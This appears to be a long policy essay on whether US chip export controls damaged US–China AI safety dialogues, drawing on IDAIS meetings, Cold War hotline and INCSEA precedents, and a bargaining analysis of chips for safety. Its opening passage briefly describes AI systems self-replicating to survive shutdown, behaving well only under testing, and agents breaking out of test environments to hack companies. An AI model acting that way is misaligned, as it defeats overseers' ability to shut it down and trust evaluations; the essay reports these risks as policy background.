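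The first limit matters because a system that can copy itself to other computers could keep running after its makers shut down the original. The last one protects the other four, because regulators would find dangerous abilities mainly by testing for them, and a system that behaved well only during tests would pass. Several of the limits also restrict what developers may build, so a company could breach them before anyone misused its product.

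Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part, found "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, according to Silicon UK. Compliance has been harder to achieve. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* suggested soon after the meeting that AI developers had already crossed some of the lines or were about to. By September 2026, AI agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked other companies. Governments had not turned the Beijing list into binding rules, and the dialogues have no power to do so.

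### Counting meetings and papers

China and the West hold many unofficial dialogues on AI. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, had counted 12. The number appears in a passage about the two years since Geneva, and Kimmel gives no earlier figure to compare it with. It also includes dialogues with Europeans, and more of those would not make up for fewer with Americans. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to its *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026).

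Other sources describe a rise in dialogue without measuring it. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, by researchers at Oxford, notes that the number of unofficial dialogues has increased since 2023. The gaps between IDAIS meetings grew from about five months to six and then to more than ten, and the organisers planned the next one for early 2026 at the soonest. This fits poorly with the claim in China Focus that research cooperation has intensified under Trump, though the claim may still be true of the work itself, since the individual meetings were larger and their statements more detailed.

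The only major series that began well before the controls is the dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua, which started in October 2019. Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation, said at an event on 10 January 2025 that the two sides had held 11 rounds in five years and would hold the next in Munich in February, according to China Daily. An essay published in China Focus more than a year later gives the total as 12. If both figures were current, the pace fell from about two rounds a year to at most one or two in the first year of Trump's second term. But the essay may rely on an old figure, and the two institutions updated their joint glossary of AI terms in January 2026.

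Scientists also cooperate by writing papers together, and the data on this are better. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) calculated the percentage of American researchers' AI safety papers that had co-authors in each foreign country each year. A paper with Chinese and British co-authors counts once for each country. China overtook Britain as the Americans' largest foreign partner in 2017 and has kept that position since, although American researchers wrote most of their safety papers without any foreign co-author.

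The series ends in 2022, the year the controls began, because the data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete. Papers published in the last weeks of 2022 were mostly based on earlier research. China stayed in first place through the first Trump administration's technology restrictions of 2019 and 2020, which suggests that those restrictions did not seriously disrupt joint research on safety. But China could have kept its rank while its share fell, and the effect of the October 2022 rules remains unmeasured. Complete figures for 2023 to 2025 would be the best single test of whether cooperation between scientists suffered.

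### Pressure on the people who take part

Even when a meeting goes ahead, some people may stay away, avoid certain subjects or be penalised at home for attending. No refused visas or cancelled trips appear in IDAIS's account, though organisers who depend on two governments' goodwill might not publicise them. None of its five reported meetings took place in the United States, and the Brookings–Tsinghua group has met in third countries, or online during the pandemic. These locations don't necessarily show American hostility, because the Brookings–Tsinghua group was already meeting before the controls and neutral countries are a traditional choice for such talks.

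The clearest case of participants coming under attack involved a public discussion of existential risk from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol in Washington on 29 April 2026. His guests were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. All four guests except Krueger had signed IDAIS statements. The Chinese scholars joined over the internet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

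Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", in a post that Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* reproduces. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security. Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel* adds that there was no public finding of an intelligence breach. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash* stresses that Xue heads a committee on AI governance backed by China's science ministry. Xue does have this connection, and it is one reason for foreigners to talk to him, since a scholar with no access to officials could not pass anything on.

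Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Two weeks later Trump was in Beijing, where he agreed to official talks on AI. Xue's institute at Tsinghua, I-AIIG, publicised the scientists' event without embarrassment in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), whose title includes the scholars' joint warning.

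The episode shows that security rhetoric can make taking part riskier. A senator with a national following can ignore it, but a junior researcher who needs a government grant or a security clearance might decide a panel is not worth the trouble. The episode is poor evidence against AI safety advocates, though, because they were on the panel and the attacks came from a cabinet member, a Republican committee chairman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm had campaigned against AI safety legislation in California.

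American sanctions have done more concrete harm. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main conferences on AI research, refused papers from certain Chinese scholars in 2026 and barred them from reviewing others' work, citing US sanctions. Chinese scientific bodies then snubbed the conference, and weeks later 16 of their societies launched a group on AI governance that opposes "academic barriers" and "exclusive 'small circles'", according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*. The case concerns AI research in general, and CoinGeek, a trade publication, attributes the exclusion to sanctions and does not mention chip controls. But a count of safety dialogues would miss this harm, and researchers who meet at conferences go on to write papers together.

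Security concerns also limit what scientists can discuss. Bucknall and colleagues identify several dangers in joint research. Safety research can also make AI systems more capable, and a rival might gain more from it. Testing whether a model helps people make nuclear or biological weapons requires secret information. A partner could plant a hidden weakness in jointly developed software. The researchers recommend working on shared protocols and on ways to verify what other developers are doing, where they think the risks are lower.

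Some of this caution would exist without chip controls, because no government wants to share knowledge about weapons. But scientists need some of the sensitive tests to establish whether a model has crossed the two Beijing red lines that concern weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers who are narrowing the agenda in this way include Bengio and staff of the Safe AI Forum, who run or attend the dialogues. They support cooperation but have adopted part of the security framing, for reasons that have little to do with beating China.

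Chinese participants complain instead about export controls and the blacklisting of Chinese companies. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says visitors to the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai heard that these had become the main grievance, ahead of tariffs. Several people told them that American limits on compute could undermine safety work. These were conversations around an industry conference, and Chinese companies have a commercial reason to make the argument. Still, the subject comes up even when diplomats are absent. Siddiqui and colleagues also treat the controls as an obstacle to cooperation. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements.

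Discussing the controls has not kept people from discussing other topics. In October 2025, participants in a dialogue on the digital economy discussed semiconductors and AI together and agreed on advice to both governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). The delegates in Geneva couldn't have done that, because Washington had already ruled out negotiating about its technology restrictions.

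Western participants have doubts too, because Chinese institutions that work on AI governance are close to the state. China Focus reports that Western researchers have to consider whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion or repeating an official message. This worry arises from the Chinese political system and would have existed without the controls, though better relations between the governments might ease it.

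Anthropic's record suggests that neither the controls nor the race narrative damaged relations between scientists so badly that Chinese hosts shunned people connected with them. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, signed the Venice statement in September 2024. A month later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay proposing that democracies deny their rivals the best chips. Bowman was again a signatory in July 2025, at a Shanghai meeting that two Chinese institutes co-hosted. Anthropic has since barred Chinese-controlled firms from its services, so Chinese hosts might be less welcoming now.

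Scientists from blacklisted firms have taken part elsewhere. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of a scientific exchange that Singapore held in May 2026, lists a Huawei employee as a contributor. Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that the first such exchange, a year earlier, had corrected the "misimpression" left by the Paris summit that people disagreed about AI safety.

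### Whether governments listened

Unofficial dialogues are useful to governments only if someone brings their ideas to officials. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make the strongest claim of such influence, that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the Geneva talks. The dialogue had been meeting for more than four years by then, so it had time to do this. But they do not name an official who took up a proposal, and the dialogue and the Geneva talks covered different subjects. According to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, the dialogue's experts set up a working group to simulate military uses of AI and develop rules for AI weapons. Neither government's summary of Geneva mentions military AI. The dialogue may have given some of the people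 involved a shared vocabulary without influencing the agenda.

The organisers of IDAIS can show that they met officials, at least in China. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented the red lines to senior officials on the second day in Beijing, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The account is by FAR.AI, a research group whose founder signed the statement. This may not mean that the officials supported the red lines, because organisers tend to report enthusiasm and officials can be polite about a proposal they do not intend to adopt.

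The dialogues' influence is easier to trace through people than through proposals. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed by scientists in Venice, urged states to support AI safety institutes. Five months later, Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the Western institutes. According to MIRI, its leaders include Yao, Xue and Zeng, all of whom had signed the Venice statement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of the new body lists Chinese scientists' participation in international forums, including the Bletchley summit, among the body's origins. It also traces the scientists' concern to the late 2010s, so Venice is at most one influence among many.

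The dialogues may also have influenced a Chinese company. Zhang Peng, the head of the Beijing developer Zhipu, signed the red lines in March 2024, and in May Zhipu became the Chinese company that joined the safety commitments in Seoul. He may have signed both for the same reasons, so the sequence doesn't prove that the dialogue persuaded him. But the meetings did reach someone who could change what a leading Chinese laboratory did.

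Nothing comparable has come to light on the American side. China Focus attributes this to the separation between two groups. Researchers who attend the dialogues mostly depend on private foundations, while the people who brief Congress on AI come from think tanks concerned with competition between states. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary, for example, has no channel to the American agency that sets technical standards. Ryan Hass, who hosts a Brookings podcast conversation on the subject, says he has heard scepticism about unofficial dialogues both in government and since leaving it. If the race narrative did damage here, it was probably by making Washington less interested in what the scientists brought back from the talks.

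### Why the dialogues grew

One explanation for the growth of the dialogues between scientists is that official talks failed. China Focus argues that no international body assesses the risks of AI as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses global warming, so the research network has had to substitute for one. The network also needs no government sponsor, unlike US–China climate cooperation, which shrank when the first Trump administration withdrew its support. On this view, the dialogues may be a poor replacement for official talks.

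The dates only partly support this explanation. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began four and a half years before Geneva, and IDAIS had already met twice. In the week of the Geneva talks, American and Chinese experts also met in Thailand for what DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) calls a deeper exchange. Unofficial talks were therefore growing alongside official ones, and the longest gap between dated IDAIS meetings came after the official channel lapsed.

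Developments in AI explain the timing better. Interest in the dangers of advanced AI rose sharply in the year after ChatGPT came out, which was also the first year of the controls. The Shanghai meeting focused on deception because researchers had begun to find examples of it. As Chinese models caught up with American ones, scientists in both countries also had more of the same problems to study. Because interest grew just as the controls began, the effect of the controls is hard to detect. A growing field would have produced more dialogues even if the controls discouraged some of them. The controls may therefore have done some damage, but the increase in meetings shows that they did not make cooperation between scientists impossible.

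Funders who fear an AI catastrophe also helped the dialogues. China Focus names Open Philanthropy among the main funders of research cooperation between the two countries. Critics who say its grants to CSET and RAND harmed the dialogues should also consider that it funded the dialogues too.

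## Have rival states held safety talks while denying each other technology?

The chip controls are only about four years old, but the Cold War provides a longer record of rivals holding talks while one withheld technology from the other. The United States and its allies withheld advanced technology from the Soviet Union for more than forty years, and during that time Washington and Moscow made several agreements to stop an accident from turning into a war. China's past conduct is also relevant, because Beijing has often broken off talks with Washington and has usually said why.

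### The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc

After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the United States, Britain and France held confidential talks on restricting trade with communist countries. They set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, which began work in early 1950 and lasted until 1994. It was not based on a treaty, and its members, 17 by the end, had to agree on every decision. They kept separate lists of nuclear goods, arms, and industrial products with both civilian and military uses, such as supercomputers and semiconductors.

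Soviet leaders saw CoCom much as Beijing sees the chip controls. State-aligned media called it economic warfare, and Mikhail Gorbachev complained in 1989 that it had "bled white" relations between East and West. But Soviet diplomats rarely raised it in international forums, whereas Chinese officials raise the chip controls at almost every meeting. The Soviets may have raised it less because their intelligence services were getting round it. According to a 1982 CIA report, about 70 per cent of the militarily useful Western technology the Soviet Union acquired came through intelligence channels.

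### What Washington and Moscow agreed under the embargo

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments saw that their leaders needed a faster way to reach each other. American diplomats proposed a direct link that December, and the two sides signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, an annex covered the exchange of equipment, so the two governments were arranging to swap communications machinery during the embargo. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a "limited but practical step forward". The United States used the line during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent misunderstanding about its fleet in the Mediterranean.

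In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add satellite circuits to their hotline and, in a related agreement, to take steps against accidental nuclear war. The next upgrade is better evidence, because it came when relations were bad and Washington was trying to tighten its technology embargo. In May 1983 Ronald Reagan proposed adding fax machines to the hotline. Negotiations opened in Moscow that August, a few weeks before a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. The talks continued, and the two sides signed an accord in July 1984.

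The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 set rules to stop American and Soviet ships and aircraft from provoking or endangering one another, and required a yearly meeting to review compliance. The agreement faced its hardest test after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. President Jimmy Carter responded in January 1980 by halting licences for high-technology exports to the Soviet Union. In April, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the agreement's rules around the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea.

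The head of the US Navy then considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May, according to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviet Union might claim the United States had breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The American delegation went but declined the more lavish entertainment. Its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

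John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that the Soviets had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at the reviews, and that the Americans had changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, eventually signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union*. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records that American and Russian officers were still holding the annual review in May 2021. By then the United States had been restricting some technology exports to Russia for seven years because of its seizure of Crimea.

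In 1980 the Americans, who were denying the technology, came closer to cancelling the talks than the Soviets did, because of Afghanistan and the behaviour of Soviet ships. The Soviet navy attended four months after Carter's new restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a country will not discuss safety with a rival that is denying it technology.

### Sharing safety techniques, and refusing to

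These agreements required little of either side, because neither had to reveal how its weapons worked. Sharing a safety technique is harder. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for these locks while withholding many other technologies. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides clearly benefited from preventing accidental detonations, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets.

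Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and a co-author of the paper by Siddiqui and colleagues, has studied why Washington helped some rivals in this way and not others. It did not share its locks with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after 2001. Ding attributes much of the difference to the technology. Later locks were so closely tied to the warhead's design that explaining them would have required long contact between specialists and might have revealed how American weapons worked. Such contact requires scientists who already know and trust one another. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began building these relationships in the 1990s, but the exchanges ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs.

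Pakistan also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that let Washington disable the weapon. This resembles Chinese worries that Washington might tamper with the H200 chips it offered in 2026. Otherwise the reluctance came mainly from the United States, which feared giving away too much. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a weaker country will refuse help because it resents an embargo.

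RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from the locks: contact between experts now may make cooperation possible later, and Washington should avoid helping China build more capable AI. It suggests that it may be safer to leave out technical matters and discuss risk-management procedures or reports of accidents. This caution has some basis, because the line between safety and capability is less clear in AI than it was for the early locks. Bucknall and colleagues cite training on human feedback, which makes models safer and also improves their performance by teaching them which answers people prefer.

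But such caution leaves the weaker side with less to gain. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that when the two countries began nuclear cooperation after the opening of the 1970s, the United States led the field and China was a latecomer "eager to learn". China therefore had a reason to take part. The cooperation lasted long enough to support later work on safety, including a Stanford programme from 2014 to 2020 that covered protection against nuclear terrorism, among other subjects. Brandt and Hecker (2023) write in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* that the programme built on long relationships between scientists. In Geneva the Americans had ruled out technical collaboration in advance, so the Chinese delegates could not expect chips or much instruction.

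### What has made China suspend talks

The Soviet Union is an imperfect guide to China's behavior, and China's own record is long enough to examine. Kimmel lists several of the breaks below. The 2018 and 2024 cases come from the two governments' announcements at the time.

| Date | Trigger | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Military contacts and several official dialogues |
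| April 2001 | A Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane | Many military contacts |
| September 2018 | Washington sanctioned the Chinese military's procurement department for buying Russian arms | A visit by China's navy chief and a round of military talks |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | Military, law-enforcement and climate talks |
| February 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China did not connect a call from the US defence secretary |
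| July 2024 | The United States sold arms to Taiwan | Consultations on nuclear arms control |

Most of these triggers concerned Taiwan, Chinese territory or the deaths of Chinese citizens. China's response to Pelosi's visit also affected subjects that had nothing to do with Taiwan. The military meetings it cancelled included those under a maritime safety agreement with the United States. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, that agreement took many of its provisions, including annual consultations, from the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The Soviet agreement survived the invasion of Afghanistan, but Beijing seems readier than Moscow was to suspend talks as a penalty, so the Cold War may give too hopeful a picture of how well talks survive a quarrel.

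After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Beijing closed several channels with Washington, including the climate talks. Two months later, the United States introduced the chip controls, the most sweeping technology restrictions in decades. If Beijing had considered the controls a comparable offence, it would have had good reason to keep the channels closed. Yet Xi met Biden in Bali in November 2022, five weeks after the controls, and the two governments resumed their climate talks. Climate is remote from semiconductors, and Beijing may have wanted to calm relations for other reasons, but the controls did not prevent the talks from restarting.

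After the balloon incident, Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a telephone link set up for such crises. China's Defence Ministry declined the call, saying that shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for it. Washington had also shown its displeasure that week by postponing Antony Blinken's planned trip to Beijing.

The July 2024 break bears most directly on the AI talks. On 17 July, two months after the Geneva meeting and with the chip controls in force, China's Foreign Ministry said it would hold off on another round of consultations on arms control and non-proliferation because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. About six weeks later, Beijing agreed to a second round of AI talks. It had suspended one security dialogue for a reason unrelated to chips and left the AI channel formally open, although that channel then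 lapsed.

The 2018 case comes closest to a suspension over technology controls. The American sanctions denied export licences to the procurement department, but they were meant to punish purchases from Russia. They also named the department's head, Li Shangfu, who later became defence minister. He was still under sanctions in June 2023, when China declined to let him meet Austin in Singapore. Restrictions seem able to stop a meeting when they target the person or institution that would attend. The chip rules apply to goods and companies and do not penalise the diplomats who would attend talks.

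A list of announced suspensions leaves out talks that lapsed without anyone formally ending them. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says strategic competition has "derailed" official engagement on nuclear security, ten years after the two governments opened a joint training centre outside Beijing. It names no single cause. Thorpe, also writing for NTI, says any diplomatic event between the two countries can turn into a contest, even when its subject is unrelated to the dispute. Technology rivalry is part of that competition, so technology controls may have contributed without appearing in any list of incidents. Chinese and American experts have continued the nuclear-security talks unofficially since 2018, and met again in July 2026.

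### Where the comparison breaks down

The Cold War and China's own suspensions both count against the simplest version of the charge, that a state will not discuss safety with a rival that denies it technology. But Soviet leaders never had to accept safety rules for the technology that the West was withholding. They had built their own nuclear weapons, and they could discuss missiles and ships despite the embargo on computers and machine tools. The United States wanted China to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while restricting the chips needed to build it. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that one policy served the other, while a Soviet admiral discussing ship collisions had no such reason for suspicion.

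The nearest Cold War equivalent is the argument over Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles, partly from space. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all their strategic nuclear weapons within ten years. Gorbachev wanted to confine tests of space-based defences to the laboratory in the meantime, and Reagan refused. Reagan offered to make the defences available to the Soviet Union, as he had in Geneva the year before. Gorbachev did not find the Geneva offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum. He doubted the offer at Reykjavik because the Americans would not even share oil-drilling technology, according to an encyclopedia article on the *Reykjavík Summit*.

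Here, denying technology did affect a security negotiation, because it made a promise to share technology harder to believe. That probably wasn't why the deal failed, since Gorbachev's main objection was to the missile defences themselves. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their countries' medium-range missiles the following year, with CoCom still in force.

The U.S. State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986), the American record of the meeting, also shows why parity matters. Gorbachev said that if an agreement produced a winner and a loser, the loser "would take steps to undermine the agreement", and that there had to be "an equal footing". The history of arms agreements supports him on weapons limits, which the weaker state was much less willing to accept than a way of communicating in a crisis. The United States had many more nuclear weapons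 than the Soviet Union when the two set up the hotline in 1963, but they did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Kimmel sees the same reluctance to accept limits in China's nuclear build-up today.

Exchanging views on AI and reporting AI accidents resemble the hotline, while pausing training or capping computing power resembles the missile limits. The Geneva talks resembled the hotline, since the Americans had ruled out even a joint statement. The Cold War cases therefore suggest that China's weaker position in chips did not have to prevent a second round, but would have been a serious obstacle to the binding limits that many AI safety advocates want.

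The timing of the restrictions also differed. CoCom was more than a decade old when the superpowers set up their hotline, and the Soviet Union had never had normal access to the goods on its lists. Chinese companies had bought advanced American chips freely until Washington cut them off, and it tightened the rules several times while the two governments were trying to talk. A fresh loss may cause more resentment than an old prohibition. The memory of the Cuban missile crisis also pushed the superpowers towards agreement, whereas no AI accident had brought Washington and Beijing close to war when their delegates met in Geneva.

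## Did the chip controls give Washington leverage over AI risk?

Defenders of the chip controls often accept that the controls lost Washington some goodwill in Beijing. They reply that the controls also gave Washington leverage, without which China would have little reason to accept limits on its AI. If so, the controls may have done more for AI safety than the lost talks could have. But people use "leverage" for at least four arguments, which imply very different uses of the controls.

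### Four arguments about leverage

The simplest form of leverage is a trade of chips for safety. In December 2024, Carnegie Endowment researchers described a broader "strategy of leverage", which would use American AI exports to extract geopolitical and technological concessions. They counted promoters of international AI safety standards among its supporters. At least some people concerned with safety, then, wanted control over exports as a bargaining tool, a different aim from holding China back.

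During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He doubted that they would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead. He did not explain whether the lead made China keener to talk or Washington more comfortable talking. Domino Theory pointed out that he also did not specify what part export controls played in preserving the lead.

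Dario Amodei's main argument for export controls does not depend on China agreeing to anything. When ChinaTalk asked him in February 2025 how he came to support the controls after warning about a race, he said "the two things aren't really opposed," because he was worried about a race between two equally matched countries. His company made the same case in its May 2026 policy paper. On this view, a lead gives America time to be careful. According to Domino Theory's summary of the reasoning, if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out their products and spend less time making them safe, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

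The case for pressure comes from Chris McGuire, who helped design the controls and led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, recommended a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter controls alongside a dialogue confined to AI safety. He thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind America than about terrorists with dangerous models, and won't keep a serious agreement while it believes it can catch up. He estimates that closing the loopholes in the controls could extend America's lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. China might then find it worthwhile to negotiate for even modest limits on American AI. Washington would offer such limits in the talks, but never chips.

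Some defenders of the controls also argue that Washington should not let China have equal compute before China agrees to pause AI development, just as states give up weapons as part of an arms control treaty, not before it. With equal compute, they say, China would be well placed to race and would have less reason to stop.

| Argument | What Washington does with the controls | What China has to do |
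|---|---|---|
| Chips for safety | Eases them in exchange for commitments | Accept the commitments and keep them |
| A lead makes talks possible | Keeps them | Come to the talks |
| A lead gives time for safety | Keeps them, and slows its own companies when necessary | Nothing |
| Maximum pressure | Tightens them | Decide that it cannot catch up, and negotiate |

Trading chips for safety commitments is the only form of leverage that requires Washington to give up the controls. Someone who values the US lead for the time it provides has reason to refuse almost anything Beijing offers for the chips, so a person who supports the controls as leverage may still oppose using them to bargain.

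### When a bargain would work

A chips-for-safety deal would need to give each side more than it gave up, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that lifting the controls is worth 10 to China, while the United States loses 8, mainly in lost advantage. Suppose also that China's safety commitments are worth 6 to the United States and make China lose 4. China would accept because it would gain a net 6, but the United States would refuse because it would lose a net 2.

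If American leaders became more afraid of AI accidents, they might value the same commitments at 9. They would then gain 1, and a deal would be possible. But suppose Chinese leaders think the relief has only a 30 per cent chance of lasting, and it is worth nothing to them if Washington soon withdraws it. The expected value of the relief falls to 3, less than the 4 they would lose by making the commitments, so China refuses.

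| Case | China's expected gain | American expected gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments worth 6 to the US | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 − 8 = −2 | The US refuses |
| Commitments worth 9 to the US | 10 − 4 = 6 | 9 − 8 = 1 | Deal |
| Worth 9, but relief has a 30% chance of lasting | 3 − 4 = −1 | At least 1 | China refuses |
| Worth 9, but China has an 80% chance of complying | 6 | 7.2 − 8 = −0.8 | The US refuses |

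In the first case the two countries together would gain 4 from the exchange, even though the United States would lose. China could make the deal worthwhile for both by adding a concession worth more than 2 and less than 6, perhaps in trade. An exchange of chips for safety might therefore be easier to agree on as part of a wider settlement than on its own.

Trust is harder to establish. China would need to believe that the chance of lasting relief was above 40 per cent. The United States would have to be almost 90 per cent sure (8 ÷ 9) that China would comply, because its own gain would be so small.

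Each government has reason to doubt the other's promises. The Trump administration blocked sales of one Nvidia chip in 2025 and then allowed them, opened the way to a better chip in January 2026, and tightened the rules on remote access that November. Congress has meanwhile pushed for stricter controls. After Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA, for *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, that Trump had less room to deliver whatever he had promised. On the American side, Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two governments promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets. The agreement was short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither government trusted the other to judge intent. McGuire thinks nobody could currently verify a Chinese promise to limit AI.

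Exchanging concessions in small steps would help. If China could drop its commitments whenever Washington withdrew relief, its expected loss from those commitments would fall to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, well below its expected gain of 3, and the deal would survive. The United States would still gain slightly, with an expected benefit of 2.7 and an expected loss of 2.4. In practice, neither side could take everything back. Chips that had reached China would stay there, and Washington would keep what it had learned about weaknesses in Chinese models.

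### Did anyone offer chips for safety?

No formal offer from either government is publicly known. Before the Geneva talks, American officials ruled out negotiating over technology controls. Singer writes that any such deal should be rejected in 2026 "just as it was rejected in 2024", which implies that someone had raised it, but he does not say who. McGuire recalls that Chinese diplomats in Geneva "complained about U.S. export controls". Both describe a demand for relief, but neither mentions anything China offered in return.

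In August 2025 Beijing took its request to the trade negotiators, seeking looser chip controls as part of a broader trade deal, according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). It argued that the controls stopped Chinese firms from making their own AI chips. So China was offering trade terms in return, and it wanted the means to make chips as well as the chips themselves.

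By 2026 the two governments were keeping chip controls separate from their talks on AI. After preparatory talks that September, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls had not been on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. The conditions that the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian had set a few weeks earlier were about equal rules for American companies. In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Bessent said Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips, so relief from the controls was not what led Xi to agree (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

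American specialists who disagree about much else support keeping export controls out of the talks on AI risk. McGuire would exclude them because he wants to tighten them. Kimmel thinks they belong in the economic channels where officials already discuss them. MacCarthy and Schonander, who want cooperation and criticise McGuire's goals for it, would also leave export controls out. Singer rejects both trading chips for safety and any grand bargain that would end the competition in AI. They may be right that a dialogue works better without the dispute over controls, but few people advising Washington want to use the leverage that defenders say the controls provide.

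Some people outside government have called for a larger agreement with China. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) urged Trump to strike an "AI deal" with China that could define his legacy. According to The Wire China, the financial journalist Sebastian Mallaby wants an agreement on AI safety like the Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons, but he argues that the chip controls have failed. He therefore bases his case on the danger both countries face and doesn't suggest that the controls will win concessions.

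If pressure from the chip controls had been the main influence on China's position, China should have given more ground on AI risk soon after the controls tightened. Its clearest commitment, the nuclear statement of November 2024, came more than a year after one tightening and about two weeks before the next. The controls may still have given Washington some leverage without an explicit offer, because Beijing knows that Washington can tighten the rules. Governments seldom admit to conceding under pressure, so the public record might look the same whether or not China did.

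### What Washington got for the H20 and the H200

In August 2025 Trump let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips, including Nvidia's H20, to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) wrote that the decision turned the control regime "into something like a bargaining chip". Bessent called the revenue-sharing deal a "beta test" that the administration might extend to other products. On 8 December Trump announced that American companies could sell better chips, including Nvidia's H200, for a 25 per cent share, according to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from the hawkish American think tank FDD.

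American companies owed these payments, though their Chinese customers may have borne some of the cost through higher prices. Trump said he had discussed the December decision with Xi, so he could have asked for something on AI safety, but the reported terms of both sales included nothing about it.

Officials also hoped to gain influence by selling chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers would get "addicted to the American technology stack". In theory, this dependence would give Washington leverage, because China would have more to lose if Washington cut off supply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made a similar argument to Trump.

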